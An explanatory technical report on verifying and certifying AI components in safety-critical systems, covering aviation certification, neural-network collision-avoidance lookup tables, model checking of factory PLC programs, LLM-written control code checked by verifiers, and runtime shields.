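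To verify a network that takes camera images, researchers have tried putting a second network, an image generator, in front of it. In one set of competition problems, the generator takes an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces the camera image that the controller uses. The combined network has these four inputs, so a property can refer to the aircraft's position directly. Nine tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover wet taxiways if the generator hasn't learned to produce images of them.

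Assuming a limit on the perception error seems a better approach. In the taxiing example, suppose a camera network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line with an error *e*, and the controller moves the aircraft by half the estimate. The new distance is

*x* − ½(*x* + *e*) = ½(*x* − *e*).

If the aircraft starts within 1 metre of the line and the error never exceeds 1 metre, the aircraft always stays within 1 metre. If the error never exceeds 0.2 metres, the aircraft gradually settles to within about 0.2 metres. The proof treats the camera network as an unreliable sensor, as the valve model treated PV's switches, and does not involve pixels.

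Nobody has proved the assumption itself, so engineers have to support it with tests in the conditions where the aircraft will operate. A network that mistakes a road marking for the centre line could be wrong by many metres for several seconds. A runtime guard could compare the camera's estimate with another sensor and stop the aircraft when they disagree. The approach is still useful because it replaces a question that nobody can formalise with a measurable number, and it shows how accurate the camera network has to be.

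### Large language models

Complete verification of a large language model is far out of reach. α,β-CROWN left 77 problems unsettled on vision transformers with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions of parameters. The property to be verified is also harder to state for text than for images, because a reply can be harmful in countless ways and small changes in wording can reverse a sentence's meaning.

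The competition's sentence classifiers show what researchers verify instead. One classifier detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions. In each, a language model converts a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings with the same meaning, converted them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The verifier checks whether the small network gives every point in the box the same label.

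The proof does not cover the language model. A rewording that the researchers didn't think of may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The researchers suggest using such verified classifiers to filter the input to a larger model. Such a filter could be a useful runtime guard, but its proof would not cover how the larger model responds to a question that gets through.

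For networks too large to verify, Levy and Perl recommend sampling. Their method, RoMA, makes many random changes to an input and each time records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often the confidence would exceed a chosen limit. It needs no access to the network's weights. On ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1 percent of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours.

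This is good evidence about common failures but much weaker about rare ones. Levy and Perl give one failure in a billion hours as the usual limit for a critical flight function. No practical number of samples would contain many failures that rare, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve, and they acknowledge that the values don't always follow it. RoMA is also not meant to measure how a network responds to an attacker, whose changes would be deliberate rather than random.

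## What would it take to certify a neural network in an aircraft?

A developer would have to convince a regulator that the network does what the aircraft needs in all the conditions where it will be used, and that it has no other behaviour that could cause harm. Regulators have an established process for checking this in conventional software, but several of its steps assume that people wrote the program's logic. In September 2026 the European and American regulators were still working out replacements for those steps, starting with functions whose failure does little damage.

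### How regulators approve airborne software

Engineers first identify the worst effect that a failure of each aircraft function could have. The severity of that effect determines how rare failures must be and the software's design assurance level, from A to E. Green Hills Software (2025) lists the effects for each level. The last column shows how much of the code the tests must exercise under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that both regulators accept.

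| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition within every decision, shown to matter independently |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No requirement |
| E | None | DO-178C does not apply |

DO-178C requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. For example, if the flaps must not extend above 200 knots, a reviewer can find the line that compares the speed with 200, and a tester can try 199 and 201. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers also examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. The standard does not require developers to state a program's probability of failure, because nobody has a good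 way to measure it.

Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the program may contain a function that nobody asked for. Measuring coverage is therefore partly a search for unintended behaviour.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The method must be sound, and developers must justify every assumption. If proofs replace tests, developers need another way to show that the requirements are complete and the code contains nothing unintended. They must still run some tests on the type of computer used in the aircraft, because a proof about source code doesn't cover the hardware.

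Levy and Perl state that no recorded airliner crash has resulted from a failure in software certified under DO-178. This impressive record depends on what counts as a software failure. Before each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software was following its design when it pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The DO-178 process is good at making a program match its requirements but much weaker at detecting a bad requirement.

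### Where a network breaks the chain

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain which steps fail for a learned component. The first is tracing. A requirement can specify what a network should recommend, but no part of the requirement corresponds to any particular weight, and the details of the network's behaviour come from the training data.

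Structural coverage also loses its purpose, because a single input can exercise nearly all the code that runs a network. A developer could meet the level A coverage target without learning anything about unintended behaviour.

DO-333 doesn't solve this by itself. The code that runs a network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and developers could prove it correct by ordinary methods. That proof would show that the computer evaluates the network correctly, but not that the weights are good. Proving properties of the weights requires a neural network verifier. Because these verifiers can give wrong answers, a developer would need to justify the tool's soundness before getting certification credit for its proofs.

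Conventional testing can't easily show how a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Developers also train networks on powerful machines, with software that is often unsuitable for an aircraft, and then convert them for a small onboard computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this conversion can introduce subtle differences between the trained network and the one installed in the aircraft.

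### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a process called learning assurance. It aims to find and correct errors in how a network learns, so that the network meets its requirements and performs well on new inputs. EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a company that builds vision systems for aircraft, in a joint report that also introduced the W-shaped process.

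Conventional development is often drawn as a V: engineers work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. The W adds a second V for learning:

1. The engineers write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which it is meant to operate.
2. They collect and label data, check that the data represent the whole ODD, and set some aside for testing.
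3. They train the network and verify it on the test data.
4. They convert it into the version that will fly, and verify that version again on the aircraft's hardware.
5. They integrate it with the rest of the system and test the whole against the original requirements.

EASA's concept paper sets objectives for these steps. One asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform in use than in development. Suppose a finished network gets a fraction *e* of *n* test inputs wrong, and the developers drew those inputs independently from the conditions of use. Then, with confidence 1 − *δ*, its true error rate is at most

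*e* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

With 10,000 test images and 99 percent confidence, the second term is about 1.5 percentage points. That may be good enough for a function that gives a pilot optional advice, but it is no help for one that may fail only once in a billion hours. The images must also be independent, so 10,000 consecutive video frames from one approach to a runway would not qualify.

Bounds that rely on the training data are weaker still, because training has already fitted the network to those data. Christensen and colleagues note that, in EASA's view, such bounds are often too loose for large networks. EASA's 2026 draft separates the bound that developers predict in advance from the one they verify afterwards.

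Other objectives require evidence of stability across the whole ODD, including unusual combinations of conditions, and of robustness in adverse conditions. Formal methods could supply some of this evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, studied how in a joint project that ended in 2023, using a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings. EASA's concept paper now mentions formal methods as a promising way to show robustness.

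Slides by Cofer (2023) of Collins give an example from a related study of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The verifier Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Structural coverage should reveal this kind of unintended behaviour in ordinary code, but it can't in a network. However, somebody had to think of the property before Marabou could check it, and Cofer lists coverage of the input space as an open question.

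EASA leaves the choice of methods to the developer. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use for these objectives. This flexibility is sensible while the methods are changing fast, but a company can't know beforehand whether its evidence will be enough.

### The rules in late 2026

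EASA also sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people, and these levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. EASA (2026) describes AI Level 1 as assistance to a person, Level 2 as cooperation under human oversight, and Level 3 as automation with little or no human intervention. The main documents stood as follows in September 2026:

| Document | Status | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
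| EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Consultation over; EASA's responses pending | General requirements for AI Levels 1 and 2 | AI Level 3; rules for each area of aviation |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Networks trained before service on labelled examples | Assurance levels A and B |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation ended on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and AI Level 3 | Not yet final |
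| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) roadmap | Published in 2024 | Individual projects, starting with low criticality | Detailed rules; at first, networks that keep learning in service |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Under development at last report | Assurance levels C and D | Assurance levels A and B |

EASA wrote the proposed rules in response to the EU's AI Act and published them in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that it was due in 2026.

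EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper under its current roadmap. The paper includes symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or models, so it presumably covers diagnosis engines such as Livingstone.

A developer can apply for certification before the rules are in place. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, requires an applicant to meet every applicable objective in the concept paper. EASA issued the condition after receiving a proposal to include a neural network in a real product. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several companies had applied this way and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of 2025.

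A joint group of EUROCAE and SAE, which write aviation standards in Europe and the United States, is developing the industry standard. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 (AS6983 in earlier papers) in the United States. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The group planned to publish the standard in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's annual report that June still listed it as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The group's members, who include the regulators, have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

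The FAA started from individual projects instead of general rules. It also objects that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants each applicant to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data, then show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA seems right to look first at the finished network, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But tests of the finished network can't show that failures are as rare as levels A and B require, so a regulator will probably want evidence about the development process too.

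### What regulators have accepted so far

The clearest case is a small network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Its assurance level is D because it only gives advice and the pilot decides. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain (ODD), the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an "issue paper" that sets out how such evidence can meet the existing regulations. The network still had to meet the usual requirements for its level.

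This is a modest precedent. The FAA agreed on a way to show compliance for a function chosen because its errors have minor consequences. The agreement doesn't by itself put the network into service.

PilotEye, a more ambitious product, uses cameras and a Daedalean neural network to detect drones, gliders and other aircraft that may not broadcast their position. Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes* reports that the avionics company Avidyne applied for FAA approval in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the application at the same time. In 2025, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with both regulators.

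Research has gone further than approvals. Christensen and colleagues cite studies that fit learned components into the conventional process up to level C, including a network that classifies runway signs. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report GE researchers wrote for the FAA, covers a level A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. The field still seems to be working towards comprehensive assurance.

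### A network with a list of its mistakes

Collision avoidance is beyond the present limits. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) write that a wrong instruction could be catastrophic, so a collision avoidance network would probably need level A or B. Their Safety Net is a design for a network that developers can check completely.

The design addresses the memory problem that led researchers to try neural networks for ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, the planned successor to today's collision-avoidance system. The full calculation for ACAS X produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Even after a reduction by a factor of about 180, the horizontal table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, and current flight computers have only a few hundred megabytes.

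Networks can compress the table, but they get some entries wrong. A Safety Net corrects them in four steps:

1. The developers train a network on every entry in the table. They hold nothing back for testing, because the network only has to reproduce a known list.
2. They run it on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. They store each input that it gets wrong, with the right advice, in a small lookup table.
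4. In flight, the system searches the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

Even a poor network then gives the right advice for every entry, but it needs a larger lookup table. Christensen and colleagues looked for the smallest combination of network and table by varying the number of layers from 2 to 7, the units per layer from 25 to 200, and the type of unit. They trained each design five times. Three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best, and the simple ReLU did better than two newer alternatives. Training the networks to pick the best advice worked better than training them to reproduce all the scores.

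They applied the method to HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. The last two rows of this table are simple arithmetic from their figures.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers × units | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
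| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from 4 GiB | about 860 times | about 18 times |
| Plain list with one byte per entry | about 2 MiB | about 35 MiB |

An agreement of 97.77 percent still leaves about 800,000 wrong entries, which take up nearly all the memory in the vertical system, but both systems fit on a current flight computer. On a workstation, they produce a result in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and ACAS X needs only one result per second.

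The reductions are less impressive than they look. The 4 GiB figure is for ACAS X, and the HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller. A Safety Net stores only the best advice for each entry, so a plain list of that advice would do the same job. The list doesn't need to store the inputs, because the position of each byte identifies its entry. As the last row shows, it would take less than half the memory of the horizontal Safety Net and about a sixth of the memory of the vertical one. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but the list can also be packed more tightly, to about 17 MiB. At these sizes, an engineer could leave out the network and certify an ordinary table.

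Compression would matter more for the real ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of its full table has about 1.2 billion entries, so even one byte per entry would be too much for current hardware. They say the sizes they report are meant to demonstrate a method, not to predict the size of a certified system. Whether a Safety Net would fit depends on how many mistakes the networks would make on the full table, which nobody yet knows.

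### What "100% correct" means

Christensen and colleagues claim that their Safety Nets are 100 percent correct across the "discretized" ODD, meaning at the points listed in the table. A real aircraft's measurements nearly always fall between those points, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest point before it looks for an answer.

The original systems instead interpolate between the scores at neighbouring points, and this can give different advice. Suppose two neighbouring points in the horizontal table, at distances of 1,500 and 2,000 feet, have these invented scores, where the highest score wins:

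| Distance to the intruder | "Strong left" | "Clear of conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 feet | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1,800 feet, interpolated | 0.60 | 0.34 |

At 1,800 feet the original system would order a strong left turn. The Safety Net would round the distance to 2,000 feet and report no conflict, even though it matches the table at both listed points.

This difference might not last long. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, so in a head-on encounter the intruder would be much closer to 1,500 feet at the next update one second later. At long range the points are up to 8,000 feet apart, and different advice could persist for ten seconds or more. Bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can misplace an intruder at 40,000 feet by about 3,100 feet to the side. The effect on safety depends on the whole encounter, which a check of single points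 doesn't cover.

Damour and colleagues published an earlier Safety Net in 2021 that offered a stronger guarantee. They divided the inputs into boxes with table points at the corners. For each box, a verifier checked whether all the advice the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. If the verifier couldn't confirm this, the box went into the lookup table. The guarantee therefore covered the continuous space between the points.

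It covered only a small part of the problem. The verifiers checked 304,000 boxes for the horizontal system, but only at fixed speeds for both aircraft and only at the moment of closest approach. The networks alone took up 122 to 218 MB. Christensen and colleagues check both systems at every time in their tables, using a simpler test that needs no neural network verifier. Their test covers only points, and they leave continuous regions to future work.

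This gap weakens their claim to meet EASA's objectives by construction. They argue that checking every point reduces the generalisation gap to zero and provides the evidence of stability. That is true of the table's points, but EASA asks for stability across the whole ODD, and the distance to an intruder is continuous. The developers could treat rounding as part of the design and analyse its effect on complete encounters.

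They would also need to repeat the check on the aircraft's own processor, because rounding could change a close decision. Checking all 39 million entries would take about half an hour at the speeds measured on the workstation, and about two days on a processor a hundred times slower.

The method also needs a table of correct answers. Such a table exists for collision avoidance, but nobody can list every camera image with its correct answer for a network that finds runways. A Safety Net therefore can't help with most of the tasks for which engineers need a network.

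Agreement with the table is useful only if the table gives safe advice. An optimisation program calculates the table's scores from a model of how aircraft move and from penalties that people chose for outcomes such as collisions and unnecessary alarms. If the model is wrong about how quickly a pilot responds, a Safety Net will reproduce the resulting bad advice exactly. The reachability proofs for HCAS and VCAS address the separate question of whether the advice is safe.

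The two tables also rest on restrictive assumptions. Christensen and colleagues assume airspace in which every aircraft broadcasts its position, and a pilot who checks that each instruction is safe to follow. Both aircraft in the horizontal table fly at about 120 knots, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A simple check can detect an intruder outside the table's limits, but the aircraft then has no verified advice, and another part of the system has to determine the response.

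## How can AI be used in factory control when it cannot be fully verified?

Engineers have two main options. They can have a language model write an ordinary control program and check it with a model checker before installing it, or they can let a learned controller run the plant while a small verified program blocks its dangerous commands. Neither option requires verifying the AI itself, but both depend on stating the right safety property.

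### A program that repeats every few milliseconds

Most factory equipment runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and operate valves, motors and lamps. A PLC repeats the same scan cycle for as long as it is on. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, describe four steps:

1. The PLC reads all its sensors and stores a copy of the readings.
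2. It runs the whole program once, using only that copy.
3. It sends the results to the valves, motors and other outputs.
4. It handles communications and resets a watchdog timer, which confirms that the scan finished normally.

One scan usually takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. The stored readings don't change while the program runs, so each scan is a single step of a transition system. The state is everything the program remembers between scans, such as timers and counters, and the inputs are the sensor readings. Each combination of state and readings has exactly one successor, because the program runs its instructions in a fixed order. The kind of interleaving that stalled the Remote Agent therefore can't occur within one scan.

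Engineers had to write a model of the equipment for the Mars propellant plant, but a tool can derive a PLC's model from its program. The model checker usually allows any sensor readings at each scan. This covers broken sensors, but it can also produce counterexamples that could not occur in the real plant.

### What CERN found in its safety programs

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed a tool called PLCverif for this purpose. CERN has used it since 2019 and released it as open source in September 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022). It translates Siemens PLC programs into input for several model checkers, including nuXmv, the successor to NuSMV.

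Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, applied PLCverif to the system that protects people from the beam of CERN's SPS accelerator. The accelerator has 16 access zones. All the zones run the same program, but each has its own configuration of doors, emergency handles and safety devices, so testing every configuration is not practical. The design document had 106 formulas for the program's 29 modules. Fernández and colleagues give results for two of the modules:

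| Module | Size | Combinations of inputs and settings | Property | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door and handle monitoring | About 700 lines | 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ | The module correctly works out whether a zone is safe (16 cases) | 41 seconds | True |
| Switching between beam and access | About 1,200 lines | 6.5 × 10⁹¹ | Conditions for turning on beam mode | 93 seconds | False: the formula lacked a variable |
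| Switching between beam and access | About 1,200 lines | 6.5 × 10⁹¹ | Conditions for releasing an access key | 147 seconds | False: the program lacked variables |

The last row shows a real program error in a function that helps keep people away from radiation. The engineers corrected it before the system went into service. The module with far more combinations was quicker to check, probably because most of its combinations come from settings that don't affect one another. Fernández and colleagues ran into state explosion in some other modules.

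CERN later verified a similar program for GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) say they believe this was the first time one organisation had trusted another to verify a complete, real, safety-critical PLC project. Three separate teams wrote the requirements, the program and the proofs.

Across CERN's projects, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement. The program did what the engineers wanted, but they had not written it down properly. For example, one requirement might be to turn an output on when signal A is present, and another to turn it off when signal B is present. If both signals arrive together, the later instruction in the program takes effect, so a programmer could change the plant's behaviour by reordering two lines. When a counterexample reveals this conflict,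 the engineers have to decide what should happen.

The GSI program also used ready-made Siemens functions whose code is secret. The verification team wrote its own version of each one and compared it with the original in a simulator. For a function that checks whether a device has responded to a command in time, the team wrote about 100 lines of code and simulated six sequences of 25 scans each. The proof for the whole program therefore relies on testing to show that the two versions match, and the original might still behave differently in a sequence that nobody simulated.

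Dantas and colleagues point out other limits of PLCverif. Its default model checker is bounded, so it covers only a fixed number of scans. Its nuXmv option can cover all future scans but becomes slow when a program contains timers with many possible values. PLCverif also doesn't accept ladder diagrams, a graphical language that they say is used for over 60 percent of installed programs in North American and Japanese manufacturing. Their tool accepts ladder diagrams and uses induction. It was 400 to 2,000 times faster than nuXmv's BDD method on programs with many timers. The developers ran these tests themselves, with eight runs on four programs, so the results are weak evidence of how the tool would perform on a system as large as GSI's.

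### Language models that write control programs

Language models now write PLC programs that usually compile but often control the plant wrongly. *PLCWorld* (2026) connects generated programs to simulated plants and counts how many test cases they pass. When the models wrote programs directly, GPT-5.5 passed 63 percent of the cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash 61 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 49 percent. The much older GPT-4o passed 2 percent. This is fast progress, but failing more than a third of the tests is still unacceptable for a safety program.

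One remedy is to run a verifier on each draft of the program and return any errors to the language model until the program passes. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM4PLC, an early system of this kind that combines feedback from a compiler and a model checker with guidance from the user.

*PLCWorld* notes that LLM4PLC's formal check covers an SMV model that the language model wrote from its plan, not one derived from the final program. The plan can therefore pass the check while the program does something else. A separate compiler accepted 99 of LLM4PLC's 100 final programs, but compiling shows only that the PLC can run them. Another system, Agents4PLC, derives its model from the code, though only for part of the programming language.

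Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a more thorough loop, called FORGE, for safety controllers written in Java. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the Java from a list of numbered requirements. It has to use a restricted style, with a fixed structure of nested "if" statements, so that another program can recover the controller's modes and transitions from the code. FORGE then produces three formal descriptions of the controller and gives each to a different tool:

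| Tool | Method | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Proof about individual pieces of code | Each transition meets its contract, for example by ending in the right mode |
| FDR4 | Model checking in CSP, a language for communicating processes | The controller never gets stuck or cycles forever through internal events |
| Isabelle | Theorem proving | Every mode has an operation that can run, and every operation preserves the stated invariants |

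When a tool reports a failure, FORGE converts it into an instruction about a particular part of the Java code, and the language model revises the program.

The researchers tried FORGE on a small ground robot (23 requirements), a safety controller for an underwater vehicle (51) and a robot that searches for chemical leaks (81). They ran the loop five times for each controller, and all 15 runs passed all three tools within two or three attempts. None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed. In another 15 runs, the language model received errors from the compiler and the translation steps but not from the verifiers, and every final program failed at least one verifier.

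This is good evidence that programs need the verifiers' feedback to pass verification, but weaker evidence that the first drafts were dangerous. Eleven of the 30 single attempts didn't compile, and all ten drafts for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word. In another case, Isabelle reported an error because the chemical robot's final mode contained no operation. The empty mode was harmless in the Java program, and adding a step that does nothing fixed the error.

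FORGE's first version also generated some properties that were simply "true". Every program satisfies such a property, so without further checks the loop would have reported success on the first attempt. Wei and colleagues replaced these properties and added an automatic search for others like them.

More seriously, FORGE derives Dafny's contracts from the Java code they are supposed to check. Suppose the underwater vehicle should start avoiding an obstacle at 10 metres, but the code sets the distance to 1 metre. The contract would presumably contain the same mistake, so Dafny would accept the code. FORGE checks that every requirement has some corresponding code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this catches missing code but not incorrect code. They have also not proved that the extracted models mean the same as the Java code. They describe the results as evidence for a human assurance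 engineer to review.

### When the property is wrong too

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, estimate how long a loop between a language model and a verifier will run. They assume that a program has to pass four stages and that each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability *δ*. Each stage then takes 1/*δ* attempts on average, and all four take 4/*δ*, or eight attempts if *δ* is one half. The loop will almost certainly finish as long as *δ* is above zero.

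More than 90,000 trials agreed with this formula, but they were random draws from the same mathematical model, not runs of a language model, so the agreement mainly confirms the arithmetic. A real language model may repeat the same mistake every time, in which case more attempts won't help.

A loop that stops when the verifier accepts a program can still produce an unsafe one. If the language model writes both the program and the property it is checked against, both may contain the same mistake, and the verifier can then accept the program.

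Consider a tank with a level sensor that reads from 0 to 10. At each step, the controller sets the inflow to 0, 1 or 2 units, and 1 unit flows out. The tank must not overflow. A language model might misread this requirement and write a program that closes the inlet when the level is above 10, along with the property

G (level > 10 → inflow = 0).

The sensor never reads above 10, so the property holds vacuously and the verifier accepts the program on the first attempt. The tank can still overflow, because the program allows an inflow of 2 at level 10. An engineer who independently wrote "at level 10, the inflow is at most 1" would get a counterexample. A simulated plant would also reveal the mistake if one of the tests filled the tank.

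GSI's division into three teams seems the right precaution. A language model can replace the programmers, but the people who know the plant should write the requirements, and somebody other than the language model should turn them into properties. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a related precaution for a PLC programming assistant that can do anything from answering questions to deploying code. An engineer controls every step with real-world effects. This prevents unapproved changes, but the engineer still has to notice when a plausible program is wrong.

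### A shield for a tank

A neural network that controls the tank directly has no code that a PLC verifier could usefully check. Engineers can instead put a runtime guard between the network and the inlet valve.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed one well-known form, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The complex controller normally runs the plant. The switch transfers control to the simple controller while it can still keep the plant safe. For the tank, the simple controller could just close the inlet.

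A shield interferes less. It works out in advance which commands are safe in each state and replaces only the unsafe ones, so the learned controller stays in charge. The rule for the tank follows from the level after one step:

next level = level + inflow − 1.

An empty tank with no inflow stays at 0. The next level must not exceed 10, so the inflow can be at most 11 − level. This allows all three commands up to level 9, but only 0 and 1 at level 10. Every allowed command keeps the level at 10 or below, where closing the inlet is always possible, so the shield always has a safe command available. If the tank starts within its limits, it never overflows, whatever the neural network outputs.

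This shield assumes that the tank keeps draining. If the pump that empties it might stop, the worst next level is level + inflow, so the shield can allow an inflow of at most 10 − level.

A slow valve makes the problem harder, because a command can be safe now and leave no safe command for the next step. Suppose the inflow can change by only 1 unit per step. The state must now include the current inflow as well as the level, which gives 11 × 3 = 33 states. A program can compute the shield with the same kind of search that a symbolic model checker uses:

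1. Start with all states in which the tank has not overflowed.
2. Remove every state in which each available command could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.
4. In the remaining states, allow only commands that are certain to stay inside the set.

The first round removes one state, level 10 with an inflow of 2. From that state, the valve can reduce the inflow only to 1 in the next step, and the tank then overflows if the pump has stopped. The second round removes no more states. The shield must keep the plant out of the removed state, so it no longer allows an inflow of 2 at level 8.

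| Level | Reliable pump | Pump may stop | Pump may stop and valve is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 8 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 9 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 10 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the controller must also choose an inflow that the valve can reach in one step. A plant with dozens of linked tanks would cause state explosion again, so engineers may have to limit a shield to the few variables that matter most for safety.

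### What the guard's proof assumes

The proof for the tank depends on several assumptions that the neural network has nothing to do with.

The level reading must be accurate. If the sensor shows 9 when the true level is 10, the first shield allows an inflow of 2 and the tank overflows. If engineers know the largest possible error, they can design for the worst true level that fits each reading.

Commands must also take effect in time. Suppose the valve responds one step late and the network keeps requesting an inflow of 2. The level rises from 8 to 9 and then to 10. The shield now limits the inflow, but the valve is still carrying out the command from level 9, so the tank overflows. A correct shield for this valve must include the pending command in the state.

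The shield depends on no other water entering the tank. If the model leaves out a second inlet pipe, the shield can be useless in the factory even if it is correct for the model.

Finally, the system needs a safe state to fall back to. Closing the inlet is a good response if overflow is the only danger, but if the tank supplies cooling water to a furnace, keeping the inlet closed for too long causes a different accident. A chemical reaction or an aircraft in flight may have no command that makes it safe immediately.

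The guard is also a program, so its code can contain errors. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Engineers describe the condition to watch for, and a compiler turns the description into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that proves, for each monitor, that the C code behaves as described. The verifier uncovered several errors in the compiler. For example, the C code for a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero instead of 0. The proof covers when a monitor raises an alarm and what values it sends with it. Engineers still have to show that they chose the right condition and that the program receiving the alarm responds correctly.

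A diagnosis engine can signal the guard when some of the guard's assumptions fail. If the level keeps rising when the inlet should be closed, the valve may be stuck open or the sensor may be wrong. As in Livingstone's mode recovery, the guard can respond without identifying the fault, for example by closing a separate valve further up the pipe.

The diagnosis must come early enough to prevent an overflow. If the inlet sticks at 2 and the pump stops when the level is 5, the tank reaches 7, then 9, and overflows on the third step. That leaves two steps for both the diagnosis and the emergency valve to work. Engineers can use the twin-model method to check whether the sensors allow a diagnosis within that time.

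Some failures leave no time for diagnosis. At level 10, the shield for a reliable pump allows an inflow of 1. If the pump stops during that step, the tank overflows before any diagnosis system could report the fault. The designer must therefore use the stricter shield from the start or leave spare room in the tank.

### Checking each answer

Some industrial AI produces a plan or design instead of a stream of commands. Engineers can check each one before anyone uses it, as JPL's engineers did with the rover routes Claude planned.

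Bartsch and Goerigk (2001), in *Mechanical a-posteriori Verification of Results*, verified the results of Relais Master, an expert system for railway maintenance. Many German railway systems used groups of electrical relays that needed regular testing. Relais Master read a circuit description and planned a series of measurements for a test robot. The plan had to detect every possible defect while switching the relays as rarely as possible, because switching wears them out. Only defect detection affects safety, and it is fairly easy to check in a finished plan. The need to minimize switching made the problem hard enough to require AI.

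Suppose *x* is the circuit and *y* the test plan. *P*(*x*) means that the circuit description is valid, and *Q*(*x*, *y*) means that the plan detects every defect. Bartsch and Goerigk wrote a checker *C* and used a theorem prover to establish that

*P*(*x*) ∧ *C*(*x*, *y*) → *Q*(*x*, *y*).

If the checker rejects a plan, the system stops without giving an answer. Every plan it delivers for a valid circuit is therefore complete, even if Relais Master has many errors.

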